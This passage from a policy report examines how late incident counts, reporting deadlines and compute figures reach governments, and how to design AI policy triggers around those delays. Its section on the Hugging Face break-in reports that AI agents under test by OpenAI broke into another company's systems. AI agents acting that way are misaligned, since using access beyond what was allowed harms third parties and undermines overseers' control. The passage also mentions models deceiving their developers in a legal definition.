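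This speed makes double counting more likely. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. Duplicates also appear within the four days. For October 3 and 4, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the same fake video of an Indian actress twice and has three overlapping entries for a wave of cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms. A speech by SoftBank's chief executive warning that superintelligent AI could be dangerous also counts as a hazard, so speeches like it could help set off a trigger that used the combined total of incidents and hazards.

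The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September and about 18,100 by early October. That is almost 60 more a day, about twice the average of 30 a day in the OECD's methodology. Some of the increase may be older events, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries to match.

### More harm, more use or more attention?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

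The figure of 362 is already out of date, because the 41 records for 2025 that editors added between May and July would alone bring it to 403. The comparison with 2024 is fairer than this suggests. The AI Index gave the same 2024 total, 233, in its 2025 edition, so both years' totals probably date from soon after the year ended. Comparing 362 with a later, fuller total for 2024 would make the rise look too small.

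Even a fair comparison doesn't show that AI systems became less safe. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise to the wider presence of AI in everyday settings. If people used AI 55 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, the whole increase could occur with no change in the risk per use. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates unless they can also say how much people used the systems. A rule that restricts a product because it has become more dangerous should therefore use the rate, but a fund for victims of AI fraud needs to grow with the number of victims, whatever the reason for the rise.

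Press attention also affects the counts. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so coverage of AI in general has grown even faster than coverage of incidents. A paper based on its data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to the rest, some lose it and others come and go. A theme can lose coverage because journalists have tired of it, even if the harm is as common as before.

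A survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI conducted with McKinsey gives some evidence that doesn't depend on press reports. The share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. This is consistent with a real increase concentrated in relatively few organizations, though companies may also have become better at noticing incidents.

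### Correcting for late reports

Insurers and epidemiologists have long had to estimate totals from incomplete recent data, and their usual correction also works for incidents. Suppose that a share F(d) of a month's incidents is usually in the database d months later. If the database contains n incidents at that point, the eventual total is about

n ÷ F(d).

If 90 incidents are on record and the usual share is 60 percent, the total should come to about 150.

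The share of a month's incidents that the database holds by the end of that month can be estimated from older months. At the end of January 2026, the database had 13 incidents for January. It later had at least 29, so the share was at most 45 percent. At the end of July, it had 15 incidents for July. If July's records arrive at the same pace as January's, July's total will be at least 33. One month is a weak basis for this estimate, and a real trigger would average the share over many months.

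The correction magnifies chance variation, especially when the share is small. At a share of 60 percent, one extra record raises the estimate by 1.7 incidents. At 6 percent, it raises the estimate by about 17, so going from nine records to ten moves the estimated total from 150 to 167. Waiting a few months makes the estimate steadier but lengthens the delay, as a confirmation window does.

Changes in the speed of reporting cause a more serious problem. Suppose a new law makes companies disclose incidents sooner, raising the share on record at a given point from 60 to 90 percent. The 90 records would then imply 100 incidents, but anyone still using the old share would estimate 150, and a trigger set at 120 would give a false alarm. An editor's search of a neglected country's press can have the same effect if it turns up recent cases.

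The share of older events also differs between kinds of harm. Of the 11 records about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks that editors added from May to July, nine concerned events from 2025 or earlier. For scams and impersonation, 11 of 27 records did. Cases of self-harm often become public only when a family sues, while a fake advertisement is visible at once. If the mix shifted towards cases that take longer to become public, a single correction for all incidents would underestimate the total just as the harm was becoming more severe. A trigger should therefore use a separate estimate for each kind of harm, although each estimate would then be based on fewer records.

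No correction can recover incidents that nobody records. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to miss harms inside private organizations and to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. The correction also cannot help when the count is zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Companies know about incidents that never reach the press, but few volunteer the details. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analyzed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, notes that the database had sought responses from developers and deployers but received very few official ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that researchers broadly support incident reporting, but that proposals for it have conflicting goals and designs. Lawmakers have also set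 different reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for telling the authority | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Annual reports from a new state office |
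| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No date set |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No date set |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No date set |

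Two of these rules have changed since legislators passed them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, including a January 2027 start date. The EU's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, was due to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, the reporting duty has little practical effect. The postponement does not affect general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Companies that sign the code of practice for these models use its deadlines to meet the EU AI Act's vaguer reporting requirement.

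All these deadlines run from when the company knows about the incident, which may be long after it happened. The lag also depends on how each rule defines that starting point. If a company takes three weeks after discovering an incident to decide that it has occurred, a 72-hour deadline that runs from the decision falls later than a 15-day deadline that runs from the discovery.

The first report may also contain little information about the cause. The code of practice therefore calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A trigger that depended on the cause would be delayed until these updates arrived, as a payroll trigger is delayed by revisions.

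California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, can pass them to the governor and the legislature, but the state's public records law doesn't cover them. So a trigger that the state runs could fire within about two weeks of an incident's discovery. Outsiders could not check whether it should have fired until the annual summary came out, and perhaps not even then, because the summary will not name companies.

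Counts of mandatory reports will also be far smaller than those in the databases. SB 53 covers only developers that meet its computing-power thresholds, and it applies only to "critical safety incidents". These are, roughly, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Scams, the largest group in Atherton's August roundup, would not normally qualify. If only one or two reports arrive each year, neither an average nor the correction for late reports is much use, and a trigger would work better if it responded to any single report above a set severity.

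### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned about it in stages.

| Date | Event or disclosure | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | The break-in, as dated by the AI Incident Database | 0 |
| By July 31 | First public reports; the database creates its record | 20 at most |
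| August | METR publishes a brief independent investigation | 21 to 51 |
| November | Details emerge of a further incident on July 19, on OpenAI's own research computers | At least 113 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

The AI Incident Database had its record ready within three weeks, when most of the records its editors were adding described events at least two months old. But an early record can't show how serious an incident was. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI's account of the July 19 incident, which Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* in November, reached the public at least 105 days after the event. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would nearly double in that time. The Los Angeles Times reported that California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled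 on the allegation.

The legal reporting deadlines would have fallen much earlier. If OpenAI learned of the break-in on the day it happened, a report would have been due by July 16 under the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and by July 26 under SB 53. It isn't clear that either rule applied. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a break-in that hurt nobody may fall outside it. If the incident qualified, it could appear in California's first annual summary, without OpenAI's name, in January 2027 at the earliest, almost six months after the break-in.

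The break-in also shows how one event can raise a count more than once. On October 3 the OECD's monitor added a new hazard, based on an article about a safety engineer who had resigned from OpenAI and was calling for stronger safeguards. The article's examples included an attack by rogue agents on another AI company.

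## Compute thresholds and compute reporting

Incident reports, benchmark scores and job figures describe AI systems that already exist, but developers have to buy or rent computing power before they can train a model. The European Union and three US states use the amount of computing power to decide which models their AI laws cover. A government can get months of notice if developers have to report this amount in time. But a threshold fixed in law becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

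### Counting operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. For a language model, developers can estimate the total from the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training compute is therefore roughly

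6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the states' threshold of 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

A second method starts from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training runs at 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 of these chips would take 87 days to perform 6 × 10^25 operations.

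### Notice before the model exists

Developers choose most of these numbers before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the term "determination time" for the point when someone can first measure a quantity. A developer can estimate training compute in advance for its own budget, but it can test a model only after building it and see the effects on society only after releasing it. Compute therefore has a negative transmission lag, meaning that the indicator changes before the capability does.

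Data centers can give even earlier notice, because they take a long time to build. In 2026 Epoch AI forecast that no data center would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's work. Governments could use such forecasts to prepare testing staff or security rules before the largest training runs become possible. The forecasts don't show what the resulting models will be able to do.

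### What developers have to report

| Rule | Threshold | Timing | Contents | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and any argument against classifying it as a systemic risk | European Commission |
| California's SB 53, transparency report | 10^26 operations | By the model's release | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The public |
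| California's SB 53, report on internal use | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | State emergency office, in confidence |
| US federal rule proposed in 2024 (never in force) | 10^26 operations for a training run | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Planned training runs and large computing clusters, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, in confidence |

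Under the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act then classifies it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer contest this classification when notifying the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and a developer who disagrees must wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

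In California, by contrast, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It doesn't have to tell the state that training has begun, and neither of its reports has to include a compute figure. New York and Illinois also set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is the first to require independent safety audits of these models.

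Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 100 days, then releases it in Europe and California 60 days later. The run passes 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 on the 25th. The developer plans the total in advance, so its two weeks to notify the Commission should start before training. Even if the two weeks started only when the run crossed 10^25, the deadline would be day 17. In California, the first public report on the model would be due on day 160. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.5 between day 17 and day 160.

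### The federal rule of 2024

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The department sent them a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September, it proposed a regular reporting requirement in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

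Companies would have reported by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. They would also have reported computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the department about the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of tests in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. The law behind the rule barred the government from publishing the answers unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defense.

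For a run planned well ahead, the first notice would have arrived three to six months before training began. But a company that decided at short notice, on April 16, to start training on May 1 would not have had to report the run until July 15. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could have performed 10^26 operations in 29 days and finished the run in May.

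The rule would have required little work from companies. The department expected it to cover at most 15 of them and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. But President Donald Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as never finalized.

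### Estimates by outsiders

When developers don't publish their training compute, outsiders have to estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the length of the run. If outsiders know that a developer used 100,000 H100 chips, but not whether training took 60 or 120 days or whether the chips ran at 30 or 45 percent of their top speed, the total could be from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 operations. That whole range is above 10^26, so they can tell that the model passed that level. With half as many chips, the range would be 0.8 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26, and they couldn't be sure whether the model had passed it.

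Epoch AI maintains the best-known collection of such estimates. It treats its best-documented figures as accurate to within a factor of about 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about 30. These estimates usually come after a model's release, so they lack the main advantage of compute as an indicator. For example, on September 26, 2025, 50 days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Epoch explained why the model had used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

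Estimates of data center capacity arrive much earlier. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the power, computing capacity and construction of large sites. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* calls these "early, concrete signals" of how fast AI capacity is growing. The capacity estimates are uncertain partly because Epoch may not know which chips a site will contain. If the newest chips do twice as much work per watt as older ones, an estimate based only on power supply could be off by a factor of two. Opening dates are also uncertain. Epoch expected the next much larger sites in "late-2027/early-2028". Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show how much of it the owner uses for training.

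Chip sales are published quarterly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on November 4, 2026, that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. If that was the calendar quarter, the publication lag was 35 days. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter was published 49 days after the quarter ended.

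The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A trigger that counted chips would have missed much of the increase. Sales figures also can't show whether any one model has crossed a threshold, because buyers divide the chips among many uses. They do show how ordinary 10^26 operations has become, since all the TPUs shipped that quarter, working together at 40 percent of their top speed, would perform that many in about 35 hours.

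### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a model trained with just under the threshold performs like one that would have needed

k^t

times as much compute when the law was written. With k = 3 and t = 2, the factor is 9.

The latest broad estimate comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). Ho's best guess is that k is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters for a threshold of 10^25.

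| k | Factor after two years | Time until a model just under 10^25 performs like a 10^26 model at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 100 | 1 year |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7 months |

The estimates vary so widely partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few data points, and partly because the methods differ. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute needed to reach each of several capability levels. A weighted average across the levels gave a k of about 60, but the median was 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks and found progress that was faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. One earlier estimate put k at 2.83.

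More fundamentally, k may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for today's far larger models, thresholds become outdated partly because developers keep increasing compute. Ho finds the evidence suggestive but notes that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that better training data accounts for much of the progress.

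Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a threshold over time depends on its purpose. To keep covering only the most advanced models, they have to raise it about fivefold a year, because the largest models' training compute has grown at that rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold of 10^26 would then be 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. To keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower it by a factor of k each year. With k = 10, the same threshold would be 10^24 after two years.

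SB 53 has the first purpose, since it calls for a definition that keeps up with the frontier, although its findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Lowering the threshold would eventually stop working too. At 40 percent of top speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a month, and a cluster of that size is much harder to find than one with 100,000 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

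### Compute after pretraining and during use

The 6 × parameters × tokens estimate covers *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train the model further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. SB 53 counts this later training towards its threshold, and the EU also uses a cumulative total.

Compute is an unreliable measure of capability even when all training is counted. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ho and colleagues rated GPT-5 higher by about a year's improvement in the best models. A threshold between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

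Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early example cited by Ho, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If a company matched that result with a larger model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, the smaller model would need 6 × 10^24. It would fall below every threshold in the table of reporting rules unless regulators also counted the compute used for the original.

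A model can also perform better with more compute during use, for example by reasoning for longer or trying several answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none created duties based on compute during use. It cites work that lists heavy compute during use as one way to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold.

This gap widens as computing gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued for two years, the budget for one attempt at a task today would cover 25 to 100 equally good attempts. A model that was too weak or too expensive to worry about at release could then become useful for something dangerous, without any new training run for its developer to report.

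### Revising a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone and see it as at most a cheap first filter for finding developers that need closer scrutiny. Developers can measure compute fairly authoritatively, and the companies that run data centers may be able to check it. But compute is a poor guide to how many people will use a model or for what, and the threshold may need "very frequent" updates. The California report therefore recommends that lawmakers provide ways to change both the threshold's value and the quantity it measures. For a law about misuse, that quantity might be a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities.

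An earlier version of SB 53 allowed California's attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the California report, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

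The EU has a faster procedure, in which the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period to six months, and the Commission also needs time beforehand to prepare the change. Legislatures can also act quickly when everyone already agrees. In January 2026, New York legislators introduced a RAISE Act amendment that they had negotiated with the governor, and it became law in March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendment brought the act into line with California's law.

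An ordinary revision in California could take much longer. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, took almost nine months to pass, and came into force in January 2026. Suppose new evidence in March 2027 shows that the threshold is too high, and the department includes this evidence in its recommendations of January 1, 2028. If a bill then follows the same timetable as SB 53, the new threshold takes effect in January 2029, 22 months after the evidence appeared. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 7 if k is 3, or 68 if k is 10.

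## Designing policy rules around late signals

Most of the indicators that might trigger an AI policy reach the government late, though a compute threshold that takes 22 months to revise is an extreme case. Indicators of what AI has done to jobs usually arrive later than indicators of what AI can do, but they are better evidence that people need help. Whichever indicator lawmakers choose, they can allow for the delay when they write the rule.

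### Capability or effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, matches the type of signal to the type of policy. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Labor policy can respond to observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages. Delay does less harm there because late benefits still replace some lost income, whereas a government cannot reverse deaths from an attack.

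Responding to observed effects works only if the disruption unfolds over years, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that retraining programs, portable benefits and the budget for larger unemployment payments take years to set up. A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it makes payments, but if it also waits to build these programs and the systems that deliver the payments, workers will be unprotected when they most need help.

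There is a good case for waiting on everything else. Money spent on a speculative problem isn't available for a present one, and premature rules can burden startups more than large companies. Sarma and colleagues add that these drawbacks are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations a rule prevented. The Argument warns that early action may also help the wrong people. And AI may change the economy slowly. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay, cites a survey in which economists forecast only 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly.

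One reason to act early is that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another is that a crisis is a bad time to design policy. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that legislators in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand, and that the current ones, such as bans on new data centers, are poor. The essay guesses that a real political backlash would begin once unemployment had risen by 2 percentage points and the public blamed AI. From November's 4.0 percent, that would be 6 percent, far below the 10 percent at which Anthropic would expand income support, so Congress might replace such a rule before it was triggered.

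Lawmakers can use different signals for different parts of a policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends better data collection and pilot programs for wage insurance and training, which would be useful in most scenarios and need no trigger. A capability score could trigger more expensive preparations, and job losses could trigger the payments.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy for a late signal is to set the threshold lower. Suppose Congress wants a policy in place when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Unemployment is rising by 0.3 percentage points a month, and four months pass between the survey week and the first payment. Unemployment will rise by another 1.2 points in that time, so the threshold should be 7.3 percent. For a target X, a monthly rise g and a delay of L months, the formula is

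threshold = X − gL.

L includes the publication lag, any confirmation window and the delivery lag. It leaves out the transmission lag, which is over by the time unemployment rises.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of g, the monthly rise in unemployment. With a four-month delay, a threshold of 7.3 percent would bring the policy into effect at 7.7 percent if unemployment rose by 0.1 points a month, and at 9.7 percent if it rose by 0.6. A law could recalculate g every month, but the margin of error for a one-month change is about 0.2 points, which grows to 0.8 points over the four-month delay. Averaging g over several months would make the estimate steadier but slower to reflect an acceleration.

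For an indicator that doubles every T months, the target has to be multiplied by

2^(−L/T).

Suppose a security rule should take effect when the best public models have a time horizon of 100 hours, and putting it into force takes six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the threshold for starting the process should be 0.315 times that level, or 31.5 hours. Public models had reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, so at that rate they would pass the threshold in less than a month. If the true doubling time were 7 months, a rule triggered at 31.5 hours would take effect at 57 hours instead of 100, and if it were 2.5 months, at 166 hours.

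A lower threshold is also easier to measure, because tests run out of long enough tasks as models improve. AI companies likewise set a warning level some distance below a dangerous one.

### How many false alarms to accept

A lower threshold gives more false alarms. Let p be the probability that the condition is present, C the cost of acting when it is absent, and B the net benefit of acting when it is present. The average gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

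p > C ÷ (C + B).

Suppose upgrading the computers that pay benefits would waste $1 billion if no crisis came, but bring a net benefit of $4 billion if one did. The government should upgrade them once the probability of a crisis exceeds 20 percent. If a compulsory pause in AI training would cost $4 billion without a crisis and bring a net benefit of $1 billion with one, the probability would have to exceed 80 percent.

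C is often much smaller than the amount the government spends. If Sahm's trigger gave a false alarm, the government would send about $200 billion to households, but households would still have it. The economic cost would be the harm from raising or borrowing the money and from any extra inflation.

Using data from more people can reduce false alarms without adding delay. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber compared a Sahm rule based on the national unemployment rate with rules based on each state's own rate. In the six months after the national rule was triggered, state unemployment never fell, and it rose by at least 1 percentage point in about half of cases. After a state rule was triggered, unemployment often stayed flat or fell, partly because the first state figures are imprecise. They prefer the national rule, which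 missed few steep rises. It could work less well for AI if job losses were concentrated in a few cities, because the national rate would hardly move.

A fast trigger has a drawback even when a recession does follow. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 versions of extended unemployment benefits from 2001 to 2015. Adding a Sahm trigger never helped target benefits to periods when jobs were scarce, because the rule can fire while unemployment is still very low.

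### Combining indicators

Two indicators can reduce either missed crises or false alarms, depending on how a rule combines them. Suppose each detects 70 percent of crises and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that both miss a crisis is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so a rule triggered by either one detects 91 percent of crises. The last column of the table assumes a 10 percent probability of a crisis before anyone looks at the indicators.

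| Rule | Fires in a crisis | Fires when there is no crisis | Probability of a crisis once it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 70 percent | 5 percent | 61 percent |
| Either of two | 91 percent | 9.75 percent | 51 percent |
| Both of two | 49 percent | 0.25 percent | 96 percent |

The government should accept either indicator as the trigger for the computer upgrade, which is worthwhile above 20 percent, because that rule misses the fewest crises. Requiring both indicators is the only rule that reaches the 80 percent needed for the pause, but it would miss about half of all crises.

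These figures are for a single check. If a rule checks one indicator every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a crisis is 46 percent. Requiring both indicators to signal a crisis cuts that chance to 3 percent. The calculation assumes each month's error is independent, so it overstates the number of separate false alarms when one misleading figure persists for several months.

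Errors in two indicators are often related. The unemployment rate and labor force participation come from the same household survey, so an unrepresentative sample could distort both. The household survey and a payroll company's records would make a better pair. Requiring two indicators also means waiting for the slower one. If that is labor's share of income, a fall in January won't appear until May.

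Capability and job indicators complement each other because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a high AI score on a test of freelance work raises the probability of serious job losses from 10 to 30 percent. If a job indicator with the same accuracy as before then crosses its threshold, the probability rises to 86 percent, compared with 61 percent without the test result. A law could therefore lower its unemployment threshold once AI passed a set score.

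*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a related combination for models that AI companies use internally. It borrows from the Basel III rules, under which banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Measures of a model's power, testing and reliability over a recent period would determine its ordinary restrictions, such as limits on the tools it can use. A dangerous result on a capability test could tighten those restrictions immediately. Mehta would match the period to AI's doubling times, from weeks to a few quarters, rather than banking's multi-year cycles.

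### Testing a rule on the figures available at the time

A rule can look excellent on revised data and still fail in use. The best-known example is the formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for the Federal Reserve's interest rate:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level, and it is negative in a slump. With the figures available in early 1993, the formula closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated it with the estimates that the Federal Reserve's staff had when each decision was due. The recommended interest rate differed from the one based on later data by almost 2 percentage points at most. Waiting for revisions would have helped little, because estimates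 of the output gap were still changing substantially a year after the quarter they described.

Using the data published at the time, Taylor's formula recommends roughly the interest rates that the Federal Reserve set in the 1970s, according to *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002). It recommends much higher rates when applied to revised data, which suggests that following it could have prevented that decade's inflation. By 1975 the official output gap was more than 10 points lower than later estimates. The formula multiplies the gap by one half, so that error alone lowered the recommended interest rate by more than 5 points.

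Anyone who proposes an AI trigger should test it on first published figures, as Sahm did. The output gap is especially error-prone because, unlike the unemployment rate, it requires an estimate of the economy's sustainable output, which nobody can observe. A count of jobs lost to AI has the same weakness, because it depends on how many jobs would exist without AI. So does Anthropic's research threshold, which depends on how fast the company would have progressed without much help from AI.

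### Triggers based on forecasts

A trigger can also respond to a forecast of what the indicator will be when the policy takes effect. Central banks already do much the same, because interest rates take time to affect the economy. *Economic Projections and Rules of Thumb for Monetary Policy* (Orphanides and Wieland, 2008) found that the projections of the Federal Reserve's policymakers explained 20 years of their interest rate decisions better than recent data did. Those policymakers could depart from their projections when they saw good reason to, but an automatic trigger could not.

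In the earlier example, Congress wants a policy in place at 8.5 percent unemployment and the delay is four months. Each month, a panel could estimate the probability that unemployment will exceed 8.5 percent four months later. An estimate of 35 percent would be enough to start the computer upgrade but not the pause.

The record of AI forecasts suggests that such a rule would often fire late if it depended on capability. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

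Todd's forecasts show how large the errors could be. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 94 percent by September 2026. Under a rule that used this forecast to start preparations a year before scores reached 90 percent, preparations would not have begun by the time scores reached that level. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

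Forecasts of AI's economic effects have done better so far. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. A forecast-based trigger may therefore be safer for unemployment benefits than for security rules, although forecasters have not yet been tested on a large wave of AI layoffs.

Lawmakers can't correct the capability forecasts just by assuming faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their own scenario, one of the most aggressive. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025, so a fixed adjustment based on earlier errors might have overshot.

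A policy triggered by a forecast can prevent the outcome that was forecast. If a forecast of mass layoffs triggers wage subsidies and the layoffs don't happen, the forecast will look like a false alarm even if the subsidies prevented them. The panel should therefore forecast what would happen without the policy. Once the policy starts, nobody can check that forecast, so the panel would have to build its track record in periods when the policy was not triggered.

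### Quick starts and slow endings

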